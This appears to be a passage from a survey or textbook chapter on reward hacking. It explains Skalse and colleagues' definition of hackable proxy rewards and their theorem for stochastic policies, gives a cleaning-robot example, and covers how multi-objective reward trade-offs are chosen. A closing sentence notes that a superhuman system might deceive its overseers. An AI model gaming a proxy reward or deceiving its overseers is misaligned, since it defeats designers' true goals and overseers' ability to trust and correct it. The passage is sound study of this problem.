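Even if a designer's goal can be expressed as a reward, training may use a slightly different one. Skalse and colleagues define two rewards as *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward $J_1$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $J_2$ if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ increases $J_1$ but decreases $J_2$. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when one has a higher true reward.

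Their main result concerns the set of all *stochastic* policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, either one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract includes only the first case.) The theorem assumes Markov rewards, a finite number of situations and actions, and policies that depend only on the current situation.

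Letting a cleaning robot act at random can make its rewards hackable. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the rewards are unhackable. Cleaning one more rewarded room adds a true point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one, so a gain on the proxy can't lower the true total. Now suppose the robot can randomize whether it cleans a room. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, it earns 0.5 from each, so the switch raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one.

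For aggregate rewards, this means that almost any error in the weights makes the aggregate hackable. Suppose the designer's true objective is also a weighted sum, but training uses weights that rank policies differently. Then, unless one of the rewards is constant, some change of policy raises the training reward and lowers the true one. A cruder reward meant only to remove some distinctions doesn't avoid this, because over all stochastic policies it also reverses others.

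Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that come close to the maximum reward, so considering only good policies doesn't help. The result holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. The policies within a certain distance of the original model usually form such a set, so a penalty for moving away from that model can limit the damage but can't make the rewards unhackable.

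If a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, however, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. It proves that the repaired reward and the true reward don't rank them in opposite orders. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it applies when developers decide whether to replace one model with another.

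A proxy reward can also be hackable without ever being hacked. The definition counts every reversal, however small, including ones training would never encounter. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, although training is unlikely to find them. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest that future work should ignore small reversals and give more weight to those that training is likely to reach. Li and colleagues' theorem on easy and hard rewards does concern where training leads, but only in a much simpler model.

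Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, so they recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

### Choosing the trade-off

Keeping a list of rewards avoids fixing the weights before training, but Skalse and Abate note that a method that must produce a single policy still needs a rule for trading the rewards off.

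A rule that sounds neutral, such as ranking policies by their lowest score, also involves a choice about how to scale the scores. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and another scores 0.5 for both. The second policy ranks higher. If the developer switches to a scale that doubles the clarity scores, the profiles become (0.9, 0.8) and (0.5, 1), and the first policy ranks higher. To use this rule, someone has to decide what level of clarity is as good as a given level of accuracy.

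Vamplew and colleagues favor vector rewards because they let someone other than the engineers choose between trade-offs after training. They point out that the engineers who build a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for how people use it. They propose that an algorithm learn a set of policies covering different trade-offs, from which an overseer selects one. If something goes wrong, a record of the separate scores can show which trade-off led to the decision and what other policies would have done. The overseer can then select another policy without retraining the system.

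This works only for conditions already on the list. If the review reveals a new one, the developers have to add it and retrain the system. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They still expect a system with explicit objectives to be more transparent than one with a single reward, but they don't test this experimentally.
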